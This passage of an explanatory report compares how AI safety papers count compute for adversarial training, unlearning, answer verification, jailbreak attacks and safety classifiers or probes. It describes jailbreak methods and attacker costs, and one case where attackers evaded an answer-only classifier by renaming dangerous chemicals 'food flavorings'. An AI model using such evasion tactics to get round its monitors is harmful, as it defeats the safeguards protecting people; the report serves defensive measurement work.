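The ratio between CAT and R2D2 depends even more strongly on the unit. R2D2 takes 2,000 updates with 256 examples each, and CAT takes 780 with 64 each. R2D2 uses 2.6 times as many updates, 10 times as many examples and, by Xhonneux and colleagues' count, 708 times as many passes. CAT needs less in all three units, but a developer would react very differently to a factor of 2.6 and a factor of 708.

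Even the pass count isn't enough to work out how much a developer would save. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared R2D2 with a combination of CAT-style training and LAT. The combination used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The pass count doesn't account for parallel work, and R2D2 can run many of its candidate texts through the model at the same time.

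Skipping the search is one way to reduce compute. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that successful jailbreaks tend to suppress a pattern of activity inside the model that normally leads it to refuse. Their method, ReFAT, removes this pattern directly and trains the model to refuse without it. Every four updates, ReFAT runs 64 prompts through the model to find the pattern again. Yu and colleagues report an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per update. The extra half pass depends on the batch size. Running 64 prompts every four updates averages 16 per update, which is half a forward pass with a batch size of 32. With a batch size of 8, it would be two extra passes.

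Yu and colleagues also write that R2D2 takes 1,700 times as many total forward and backward passes as ReFAT. Their figures give that ratio only for forward passes, 2,566 for R2D2 and 1.5 for ReFAT. With backward passes included, the totals are 2,572 and 2.5, a ratio of about 1,030. Either ratio supports their conclusion that ReFAT takes far less compute, but a reader comparing it with a third method needs to know which passes they counted.

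### From "free" to "fast" adversarial training

Researchers first encountered this problem with image classifiers, where adversarial training with K inner steps slowed training by a factor of about K. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) showed that a single backward pass can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the image, and so can improve both the model and the attack. The method replays each batch m times, updating both at each replay, and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training with the original number of epochs.

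Their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, show what the replays cost instead.

| Replays per batch | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.45 | 33.92 | 816 |
| 4 | 87.83 | 41.15 | 800 |
| 8 | 85.96 | 46.82 | 785 |
| 10 | 83.94 | 46.31 | 785 |

Training time hardly changes, because all four runs make the same number of passes and updates. But with ten replays the program draws a fifth as many fresh batches as with two, and the model's accuracy on ordinary images is 7.5 points lower. Its accuracy under attack rises by about 13 points between two and eight replays.

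"Free" training was also slow in practice. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, pointed out that Shafahi and colleagues needed over 200 epochs and more than ten hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, while ordinary training took minutes. "Free" training uses as much compute as an ordinary run with the same nominal number of epochs, but an ordinary run needs fewer. Wong and colleagues returned to a single-step search from a random starting point, which takes two forward and two backward passes per update.

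Single-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the one-step attack but suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. Researchers are still working on this problem. *SORA* (2026) proposes a new fast method for image models and uses "free" training as one of its baselines, with eight replays and 10 epochs. Those 10 epochs contain as many passes as 80 ordinary ones, so a comparison at equal epochs would favour the baseline by giving it eight times as many passes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also uses "free" training in place of the full search, because it takes less compute.

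With language models, researchers have mostly reduced computation by searching for attacks in the numbers inside the model instead of in text. The one-step version carries over to language models too. Xhonneux and colleagues' one-step CAPO makes a quarter as many passes as the ten-step version, gives similar protection against GCG, and does slightly worse on general ability. They tested it on one small model and with one attack, so the protection may not hold against other attacks.

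A recent paper, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reports search FLOPs and training FLOPs separately for an R2D2-style baseline, and training is under 3% of the total for each of its three models. The paper uses 6ND for its totals. If that includes the search, it overstates the search FLOPs by up to a factor of three, since trying out candidate texts takes only forward passes. Even after that correction, the search would account for over 90% of the operations, and a count of gradient steps would omit all of it.

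### The cost table in "Fail-Closed Alignment"

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) extends the idea behind ReFAT. The method finds an internal direction that triggers refusal, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It repeats this ten times, blocking all the earlier directions each time, so that a jailbreak would have to suppress several mechanisms at once. Coalson and Hong compare costs in passes per update, which they describe as independent of the model, the hardware and the input. The table also lists each method's average attack success rate over five models and six jailbreaks.

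| Method | Forward / backward passes per update | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training on partly harmful answers | 1 / 1 | 11.11 |
| DeepRefusal, which blocks a single direction | 1 / 1 | 3.25 |
| Fail-closed alignment | About 2 / 2 | 1.64 |
| LAT | 11 / 11 | 2.08 |
| CAT | 11 / 11 | 4.53 |

Coalson and Hong conclude that their method, fail-closed alignment, is about 5.5 times (11 divided by 2) more efficient than CAT and LAT. This advantage would disappear at equal gradient steps, because one update counts the same for every method. The methods would then differ only in their results. The gap in attack success rate between fail-closed alignment and LAT is 0.44 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The difference on harmless requests is clearer, with the fail-closed models answering 88.5% and the LAT models 77.6%.

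Passes per update is a better unit than steps here, but the factor of 5.5 depends on implementation details. Coalson and Hong's program makes two passes because it handles harmful and harmless examples in separate batches. They note that combining the batches would reduce the count to about one. The advantage would then double to 11, although the model would still process the same examples with almost the same arithmetic. The count for CAT and LAT, which they take from Yu and colleagues, is also calculated as if every example were attacked, while the original CAT attacks one in eight.

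The count also leaves out the length of the run. Ten rounds over 9,700 examples come to 97,000 training examples, or about 1,500 to 3,000 updates at a batch size of 32, depending on whether the 32 includes both kinds of example. CAT takes fewer updates, 780 on its original settings.

Over the whole run, the two methods make similar numbers of passes over individual examples. Fail-closed alignment makes about 194,000 forward and backward passes, and CAT makes 234,000. For most models, Coalson and Hong also compare answers to harmless requests with the original model's answers. Unless they store the original model's outputs, this adds about 47,000 forward passes, bringing the total for fail-closed alignment to 241,000. The comparison is rough, since the texts differ in length and the CAT models they tested may not all have used the original settings. But it suggests that a longer run offsets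 most of the 5.5-fold saving per update.

Coalson and Hong offer ways to shorten the run. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a quarter of the data in each round raised attack success from 1.1% to 2.2%, compared with 40.9% for the model without this training. They estimate that combining this change with adapters and fewer rounds would cut computation about eightfold. If the protection holds on larger models, their method would need much less training than CAT by any of these counts except perhaps updates.

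### Filtering data or distilling the model

Other safety methods try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model so that nobody can bring it back. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filters such knowledge out of the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, start from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. Existing unlearning methods train a model to stop showing that knowledge, but a few steps of fine-tuning can undo them. The number of steps here measures the attacker's cost, and it too means little without the batch size. Lee and colleagues found that the removal doesn't last even when a model is trained to imitate one that never saw the unwanted material. Distillation helps by training a second model, the student,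 to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights learns the teacher's visible abilities but not the suppressed ones. Their method, UNDO, makes this more practical by using a partly randomised copy of the teacher as the student.

Consider a developer who has trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and now wants to remove some knowledge from it. One option is to filter the data and train again. Training takes 6N operations per token, and a filter with F parameters adds 2F, so the filter increases the compute by a fraction

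$$\frac{2F}{6N} = \frac{F}{3N} .$$

A filter with 400 million parameters adds 1.7%. If a keyword search picks out a tenth of the text and the filter reads only that tenth, the filter adds 0.17%.

The other option is to unlearn and then distil. The teacher reads each token, for 2N operations, and the student trains on it, for 6N. Each token therefore takes 8N, a third more than in retraining. Suppose the student needs 80% as many tokens as the original run. (All the quantities in this example are illustrative.)

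| Unit | Filter and retrain | Unlearn and distil |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 0.8 trillion |
| FLOPs | 4.9 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²² |
| Text to label as harmful or harmless | The whole dataset | Examples for the unlearning step |

Distillation uses 20% fewer tokens but about 5% more FLOPs. The ranking depends on the unit whenever the student needs between roughly three quarters and all of the original tokens. Below three quarters, distillation uses less of both. A less heavily randomised student should have less to relearn and so need fewer tokens, but it may also keep more of what the developer wanted to remove.

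If people have to judge the data, distillation needs far fewer labels than filtering. Filtering requires a decision about every document, while unlearning needs only a sample of the unwanted material, and the student can learn from unlabelled text. But a developer can also train a filter on a sample and use it to classify the rest. The two methods may then need similar amounts of human work, with most of the labelling done by the filter and counted in the 1.7% of extra compute. "Share of the data labelled" is therefore ambiguous unless a paper also reports who or what did the labelling.

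The result also depends on whether the developer would have done the most compute-intensive part of a method anyway. Filtering the data before the first training run adds only the compute for the filter, and it reduces the number of training tokens unless the developer replaces the removed text. Filtering after that run means repeating the whole run. Lee and colleagues make a similar argument for their own method, saying that unlearning before distillation adds little compute because developers often distil models anyway.

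A count of training tokens leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic text, as does a FLOP count that starts with the finished dataset. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, includes prompts that tell a language model to rewrite scientific documents as lectures and multiple-choice exams.

### When tokens are the right unit

Holding tokens or examples equal is the right choice when the data is what is being tested. Coalson and Hong compared two sets of training answers, one written by the model they were training and one written in advance by other sources. The model's own answers led to a 46.8% lower attack success rate. Because the model and training method were otherwise the same, counting FLOPs would have added little information beyond the one-off compute used to generate the answers.

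Holding training tokens equal is also the right choice when data is scarcer than compute. Suppose a laboratory has 500 examples written by specialists in biological weapons, each 256 tokens long, and can't get more. Adversarial training with ten inner steps takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per epoch on an 8-billion-parameter model, a tenth of the compute for the supervised fine-tuning run in the previous section. That is nearly eight times as much as ordinary training on the same examples, but the laboratory has plenty of compute and needs to know which method gets the most safety out of 500 examples.

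Token counts are comparable only between models that use the same tokenizer, since the same document may be split into more tokens for one model than for another. When the tokenizers differ, counting examples or characters is safer.

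## Counting samples and queries

Papers on methods that run at inference often hold equal either the number of samples (complete answers from the model) or the number of queries (calls to the model). Anyone who can use a model can count both, even through a paid service that hides the model's size and hardware. When a system picks the best of several answers, the number of samples represents the developer's cost. In robustness tests, the number of queries represents the attacker's cost, which the developer wants to be high.

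Both counts leave out the size of the model and the length of the text. An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 500 tokens does 8 TFLOP of arithmetic for its answer, while a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 2,000 tokens does 280 TFLOP, but each answer counts as one sample. The counts also leave out anything else the system does with an answer, such as scoring it.

### Voting against a verifier that writes out its checks

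The clearest case of sample counts misleading researchers comes from mathematics and science questions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing among a model's answers. In voting, also known as self-consistency, the model solves the same problem many times and the system picks the most common final answer. In the other method, a model called a generative verifier reads each solution, writes out a step-by-step check and judges whether the answer is correct. The verifier can check each solution several times, and the system picks the solution with the best average verdict. A developer who samples several replies and shows the user the safest one faces the same choice between more replies and more careful checks.

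In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote solutions to 128 high-school competition problems from the MATH test. The same model, fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o, then verified them. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched the success rate of voting while using a quarter as many solutions. Earlier papers compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions, and by that measure the verifier looks four times as efficient.

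But the model also has to write 32 checks for each of those solutions. Let S be the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution and λ the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. One model does all the writing, so FLOPs are proportional to the tokens written (the 2N estimate). Measured in solutions, the compute is

$$C(S,V) = S(1 + \lambda V) .$$

Voting has V = 0, so it uses S units of compute. Singhi and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for a solution and 2,048 for a check by the fine-tuned verifier, so λ = 2. Eight solutions with 32 checks each then use 8 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 520 units, as much as 520 solutions without checks. The table compares the eight checked solutions with 32 votes, which would perform as well if the fourfold saving held at this point.

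| Unit | Verifier | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 8 | 32 |
| Calls to the model | 264 | 32 |
| Compute, in solutions | 520 | 32 |

The verifier uses a quarter as many solutions, but it uses 65 times as much compute per solution, so its total compute is 16 times as high. This meets the reversal condition, because 65 is greater than 4.

When Singhi and colleagues plotted success against compute, voting did better at low budgets, and the verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match it. The factor is 8 rather than 16 probably because this comparison also includes runs with fewer than 32 checks per solution. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, while the verifier kept improving and finished 3.8% ahead, using 128 times as much compute. If that multiple is relative to voting with 128 solutions, the verifier used about 16,400 solutions' worth of compute, close to the 16,640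 of the largest configuration (256 solutions with 32 checks each). The gain is at most five of the 128 problems.

They repeated the comparison with other models and tests. AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA has questions in physics, chemistry and biology. A "prompted" verifier is a model given instructions to check solutions but no extra training.

| Model and test | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Compute for the final gain | Final gain over voting |
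|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | Prompted | Not stated | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

In every row, voting does better at low budgets and the verifier does better at high ones. The gains vary widely in size, and some are tiny. The GPQA test had 64 questions, so a gain of 2.5% is fewer than two questions. The AIME 2024 result is the best argument for the verifier. Correct answers are often rare on hard problems, and voting can't find them when wrong answers outvote them.

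Singhi and colleagues also worked out how a developer who has decided to use a verifier should divide the compute budget, $C$. In the main setting, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, the developer should generate 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one 2.5 times as often. A comparison that fixes the number of solutions and adds only checks therefore moves further from the best division of the budget as compute grows.

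### What the formula leaves out

The value λ = 2 comes from the token limits, but real texts are often shorter. If checks were on average as long as solutions, λ would be 1, and the total for eight solutions with 32 checks each would be 264 instead of 520.

The formula also counts only the tokens that the model writes, although a verifier has to read the solution as well. If the verifier rereads the solution for every check, the total rises from 520 to 776. If the server caches the solution, the verifier reads it only once and the total is 528. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a larger effect for a system that either certifies an answer or declines to give one. On GPQA, the system used about as many tokens as 8 votes if only written tokens are counted, and about as many as 19 votes if the tokens it read are included. With 8 votes, voting answered 35 of 100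 questions and got 29 of them right, which is too few answers to show which method was better.

A formula for compute per problem can't include the one-time work of fine-tuning the verifier. The model wrote four solutions to each of 7,500 training problems, and GPT-4o checked each solution four times, producing 120,000 checks before Singhi and colleagues discarded the wrong ones. The fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model then needed up to 16 times less compute than the prompted version to reach the same success rate. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how many problems the developer expects to run.

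How much a sample count misleads depends mostly on the kind of verifier. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares generative verifiers with discriminative ones, which score a solution in one forward pass without generating text. A discriminative verifier as large as the main model roughly doubles the compute per solution, so eight verified solutions take as much compute as generating about 16, rather than 520 with a generative verifier. Smaller verifiers add very little compute. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) tests probes with 19 million parameters and estimates that they save more compute by reducing tokens than they add. Its estimate for a large verifier counts two 7-billion-parameter verifiers as 8 billion parameters because they could share 24 of their 28 layers, but the program that produced the results runs them separately.

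The factors of 8 and 128 shouldn't be applied to safety, because voting needs answers that can match exactly, like numbers or option letters, and two replies to a chat message rarely do. A developer who wants safer replies is more likely to choose between a safety scorer that reads each reply once and a judge that reasons about it in writing. If the judge's checks are as long as the replies, a reply with 32 checks takes 33 times as much compute as the reply alone, and a comparison at equal n leaves out that difference. But two scorers of the same size that each read a reply once have equal conversion factors, so n is a good unit for comparing them.

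Singhi and colleagues matched FLOPs and left latency, the time the user waits, for later work. Neither their formula nor the number of samples predicts latency, because a system can generate many samples in parallel.

### The attacker's cost in FLOPs

Robustness tests usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets a model to fulfil within a fixed number of queries. Researchers disagree about whether queries are a good measure of the attacker's effort.

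Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025; first posted in 2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, set the attacker's budget in total FLOPs. They counted every model an attack runs, including the target and any judge, and compared five attacks on that basis. Their defence, a filter that rejects unnatural-looking text, lowered the strongest attack's success rate against Llama-2 7B from 82% to 63%. In one example from the paper, the attack took about 10¹⁴ FLOPs without the filter and 6 × 10¹⁵ with it, 60 times as many. A single example can't establish an average, but it shows that a defence can greatly increase the compute an attack needs while lowering its success rate only moderately.

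*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) makes the fullest case for FLOPs. It borrows the work factor from computer security, where engineers judge a system by the computation needed to break it. Suppose one model complies with a harmful request at once, and another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. A test with ten queries gives attacks on both models a success rate of 100%, although the second model takes ten times the effort to break.

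One study tested ten models with gradient-based, template-based and model-driven attacks (the last use a second language model) and calculated the average compute each attack needed to succeed on half of the requests. Against the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model before its safety training, every attack succeeded on every request within ten queries. Reaching 50% took 59.3 TFLOP with the gradient-based attack, 11.2 with the model-driven one and 9.2 with the template-based one. Counting queries makes the three attacks look equal because it ignores the compute used within each query. One query of the gradient-based attack includes more than 128 forward passes through the target model.

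Their FLOP count includes the judge that decides after each query whether the attack has worked, and this affects one of their main conclusions. They report that the compute needed for a template-based attack grew only 2.8-fold between a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, while the compute for the gradient-based attack grew 20-fold. The judge has 8 billion parameters whatever the target. By the paper's formula and stated text lengths, it does about 99% of the arithmetic in a template query against the small model and about 90% against the large one. A target 14 times as large therefore makes such a query only about a tenth more expensive, and most of the 2.8-fold growth must come from extra queries. Without the judge, the growth would be far steeper. (The totals in the paper are lower than the stated lengths imply, so one or the other contains an error. The judge's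 share stays the same if all the lengths are too high by the same factor.)

An attacker needs some way to tell whether an answer is useful, but may simply read it. Whether to include the judge's compute in a FLOP total therefore depends on which attacker is being modeled, and the total should come with a breakdown that shows the judge's share.

### The case for counting calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) replied that tests of closed models should hold the number of calls to the target equal, for three reasons. Every attack on a closed model has to call it, while only some attacks use a second model, a judge or gradients. Providers also limit how fast customers can send calls, and may notice repeated harmful requests and suspend the account. Finally, outsiders can count calls but can only guess how many FLOPs a closed model uses.

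He and colleagues count each answer the target generates as one call, so a request that returns ten answers counts as ten calls. They include refusals, blocked responses, and the calls an attack makes while warming up. They record calls to the attacker's own model separately and leave them out of the total.

These rules matter because other papers define "query" differently. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for robustness tests, counts forward passes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) counts both forward and backward passes through the target. If these definitions are taken literally, a 300-token answer is one query for He and colleagues and about 300 for the toolbox, so a budget of "100 queries" is unclear unless the paper defines the word.

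He and colleagues compared 11 attacks on five models, allowing up to 100 calls for each of 200 harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model-driven attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack that only samples repeatedly. Within 100 calls, the repeated-sampling attack led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The budget caused this reversal, since calls were counted by the same rule throughout.

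They also found that the model-driven attack that made the fewest calls to the target generally made more calls to the attacker's own model, while two others did the opposite. No model-driven attack was best on both counts at every success rate. An attacker who fears suspension would prefer to make fewer calls to the target, while one with little hardware would prefer to make fewer calls to their own model.

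The paper concedes that calls don't capture token use, prices or the human work of writing templates. Models that reason before answering could write up to 3,072 tokens per call and the others 1,024, so a call to some targets could be three times as long. Four of the five targets were also open-weight models, from the Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss families. An attacker who downloads such a model has no provider limiting or detecting calls, and can easily estimate the FLOPs. In that case, the only one of the three reasons for counting calls that still applies is that every attack makes them.

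### Ready-made attacks

Boreiko and colleagues admit that counting FLOPs leaves out the work of finding prompts in advance. An attacker who takes a working prompt from a published list uses zero FLOPs, even if someone else did a great deal of work to find it. Two of the attacks they tested start from prompts that people had already prepared, so the FLOP totals for those attacks are too low. Boreiko and colleagues argue that developers will probably fix the weaknesses behind such prompts, which limits the prompts' value. That may be true for a service that its owner can update, but developers can't fix a copy of a model that an attacker has already downloaded.

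When an attacker uses a ready-made prompt, counting calls to the target works better than counting FLOPs, because the attacker must still send the prompt. Neither count includes the work of preparing it.

Ready-made attacks also affect what robustness means. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that making attacks take more resources could protect a model as effectively as making them fail more often. Boreiko and colleagues are wary of defences that work mainly by making the search take more resources, because these may hide a weakness instead of removing it. Both positions are reasonable, and which one fits depends on whether a successful prompt can be reused. A demanding search deters attackers if they must repeat it for every harmful request, but if one search finds a prompt that works for many requests, the attacker needs to search only once and can share the result.

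*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accounts for reuse by estimating the dollars an attacker spends to find a jailbreak that works on at least a set share of the requests in a domain. It calculates this from the tokens in each attempt and the model's price. The estimate includes the attempts needed to confirm that the jailbreak is reliable, which can cost more than finding one that works once. Published prices can be used when FLOPs are unknown, but they also reflect factors other than compute.

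### Two models that change places

Ehghaghi and colleagues report results for two models whose ranking depends on the measure. They are Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which has about 4 billion parameters and extra safety training by reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters and was trained without that extra stage. The figures are for the gradient-based attack, on two standard sets of harmful requests.

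| Measure | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success within ten queries, HarmBench | 67% | 73% |
| TFLOP to reach 50% success, HarmBench | 189 | 400 |
| Attack success within ten queries, JailbreakBench | 63% | 67% |
| TFLOP to reach 50% success, JailbreakBench | 233 | 482 |

SafeRL is safer than Qwen2.5-7B when measured by attack success within ten queries, but less safe by the compute an attacker needs. The same pattern appears on both sets of requests, but the sets overlap, so the second result is only partly independent of the first.

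One reason is that most of the arithmetic in this attack happens inside the target, so a query against the 7-billion-parameter model takes up to about 1.75 times as many FLOPs as one against the 4-billion-parameter model. The other reason is that the success rate is measured after ten queries, while the TFLOP figure is the compute needed to reach 50% success. If an attack succeeds quickly on some requests and then stalls, the model can look weak by the TFLOP figure and strong by the success rate.

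The order seems to flip because one measure fixes the budget and the other fixes the score, while changing the unit widens the gap. On HarmBench, the attack took 2.1 times as many FLOPs to reach 50% on Qwen2.5-7B as on SafeRL. Model size explains a factor of about 1.75, so the attack must also have used roughly 1.2 times as many queries on Qwen2.5-7B. SafeRL was therefore probably easier to break at 50% in queries as well as in FLOPs. This estimate uses rounded model sizes and assumes similar text lengths, and counting the queries needed to reach 50% would settle the question.

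For models of the same size, the choice between queries and FLOPs makes little difference, because the conversion factors nearly cancel. Within ten queries, the gradient-based attack succeeded on 36% of HarmBench requests against Qwen3-4B, the model SafeRL started from, and on 67% after the safety training. The attack never reached 50% success before the training, but reached it at 189 TFLOP afterwards. By both measures, the training made the model more vulnerable to this class of attack, although it lowered the ten-query success rates of the other two classes.

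### Whether FLOP rankings carry over to time and money

Ehghaghi and colleagues defend FLOPs partly because seconds, energy and dollars each equal the FLOPs multiplied by a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract. They therefore expect rankings by FLOPs to carry over to those units. By the reversal condition, that expectation is safe only if the factor varies less between attacks than the FLOPs do.

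Their running times suggest that the factor varies. A run over 200 requests on one chip took about half an hour to an hour for the template-based and model-driven attacks, and 3 to 10 hours for the gradient-based attack, depending on the size of the model. On the smallest model, the gradient-based attack used 20.0 TFLOP to reach 50% success and the model-driven attack used 15.5, a ratio of 1.3. The ratio in hours was at least 3. This suggests that the gradient-based attack took more than twice as long per FLOP, though the comparison is rough because the FLOPs cover the run only up to 50% success and the hours cover all of it.

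The gradient-based attack used more than the template-based attack in both units. On Qwen2.5-7B, it used 17.5 times as many FLOPs, and a change of unit is unlikely to reverse a gap that large. A change of unit could more easily reverse a smaller gap, such as the one between the model-driven and template-based attacks. The model-driven attack used 1.7 times as many FLOPs on the same model, which is less than the variation that the running times suggest. The paper gives the same range of hours for both attacks, so it doesn't show which was faster.

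A ranking by FLOPs is even less likely to match a ranking by money when an attacker pays for two kinds of compute. Suppose attack A uses 100 TFLOP, all on a commercial service, and attack B uses 20 TFLOP on the service and 180 on a rented chip. If the service charges 10 units of money per TFLOP and the chip rents for 1, A costs 1,000 units and B costs 380. A uses half as many FLOPs as B but costs more than twice as much. These prices are invented, but any attack that moves work from the target to the attacker's own machine changes its average price per FLOP.

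The risk of detection has no fixed relation to FLOPs. A hundred short calls to a small model may use fewer FLOPs than one long call to a large model, but they give the provider a hundred chances to notice.

### Matching the unit to the attacker's access

Much of the dispute goes away once a paper specifies the attacker's access. Someone who has downloaded a model pays for every FLOP and can make as many calls as the hardware allows, so FLOPs or chip-hours describe the cost well. Someone who attacks a commercial service pays the listed price and risks losing the account, while the provider pays for the computation. If two services charge the same price, a larger model's extra FLOPs don't add to the attacker's cost. Qwen2.5-7B's advantage over SafeRL would then shrink to the estimated 1.2-fold difference in queries.

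Researchers can often avoid choosing a unit in advance by recording several during the same run. *AdversariaLLM* logs forward passes, elapsed time and FLOPs for each attack, and measures finding a prompt separately from sampling answers with it. Readers can therefore work out the effect of reusing a prompt. A 400-TFLOP search makes up nearly all of the attacker's compute if the prompt it finds works for only one request. If the prompt works for 200 requests, the search adds 2 TFLOP to each, a quarter of what an 8-billion-parameter model uses to write a 500-token answer.

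## Cost as a percentage of the protected model: classifiers and probes

AI companies rarely publish how many FLOPs a deployed safeguard uses. They usually report its overhead, which is the inference compute it adds as a percentage of what the protected model uses. If a model uses 100 units of compute to answer a query and a classifier uses 10 more to check the exchange, the overhead is 10%. A company can publish this figure without revealing how large its models are.

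For a classifier, the 2N rule gives

$$\text{overhead} \approx \frac{F}{N} \times \frac{t_F}{t_N},$$

where F and N are the parameters of the classifier and the protected model, and $t_F$ and $t_N$ are the numbers of tokens each one processes. A 4-billion-parameter classifier that reads everything a 27-billion-parameter model reads and writes adds about 15%.

### From separate classifiers to probes

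Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer. Both learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

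Attackers found a weakness in checking prompts and answers separately. For example, they told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that checked only the answer. An exchange classifier fixes this by reading the answer together with the prompt, a few tokens at a time as the model writes.

A two-stage cascade saves compute by screening every exchange with a small classifier and escalating only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because the user still gets an answer if the larger one finds nothing wrong.

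A linear probe needs even less compute, because it reuses the protected model's intermediate numbers, called activations. It multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 377,000 FLOPs per token, while a 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion. The protected model takes about 54 billion, so the probe's overhead is 0.0007%.

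### Constitutional Classifiers++

The January 2026 paper compares four systems. Paid outsiders looked for jailbreaks, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To count, an answer had to be at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table shows compute relative to the last-generation system.

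| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system: probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

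The exchange classifier uses 50% more compute than the last generation because it uses a larger model to read answers. In the production system, a probe screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The final score for an escalated exchange combines the probe's and classifier's scores.

The paper reports several savings, each relative to a different system:

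| Saving | System | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4-fold | Cascade | Exchange classifier |
| 8-fold | Production system | Cascade |
| Over 40-fold | Production system | Exchange classifier |
| 100-fold | Probe and small classifier, on recorded attacks | The same small classifier reading everything |

The "over 40-fold" saving is relative to the most expensive system in the comparison. Relative to the last generation, the production system saves a factor of about 29. Much of the 5.4-fold saving comes from a newer classifier model, which the researchers switched to at the same time as they introduced the cascade. They attribute a threefold saving to the new model alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else, including the cascade.

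The reduction in refusal rate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% reported for the original system. It is a drop of about a third from the 0.073% refused by the last-generation system in the paper. The cascade also refused less than the production system.

The robustness figures are based on very few successful attacks. If the production system were only as robust as the last generation, we would expect 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none would turn up about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the cascade and the production system. We can't rank the three newer systems from these counts, but we see no sign that robustness fell as compute did. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions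 against the cascade or the production system, although experts outside the programme found some against the cascade.

### How good a nearly free monitor can be

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how large a separate classifier a probe can replace. It compared classifiers of several sizes with monitors that reuse the activations of a larger Claude model. All were trained on about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The main score was the share of harmful prompts caught at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

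| Monitor | Overhead | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1%* | Worse than a classifier with 0.6% overhead |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1%* | Between classifiers with 2% and 9% overhead |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between classifiers with 2% and 9% overhead |
| Copy of the final layer, retrained | 4.25%* | Similar to a classifier with 25% overhead |

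The starred overheads are illustrative because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model. They still support the main finding that a probe that adds almost no compute can match a classifier 2% the size of the protected model.

The first two probes have the same overhead but perform very differently. The worse one averages over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short dangerous passage in a long text. The better one scores each token, keeps a moving average of the scores, and uses the highest value of that average.

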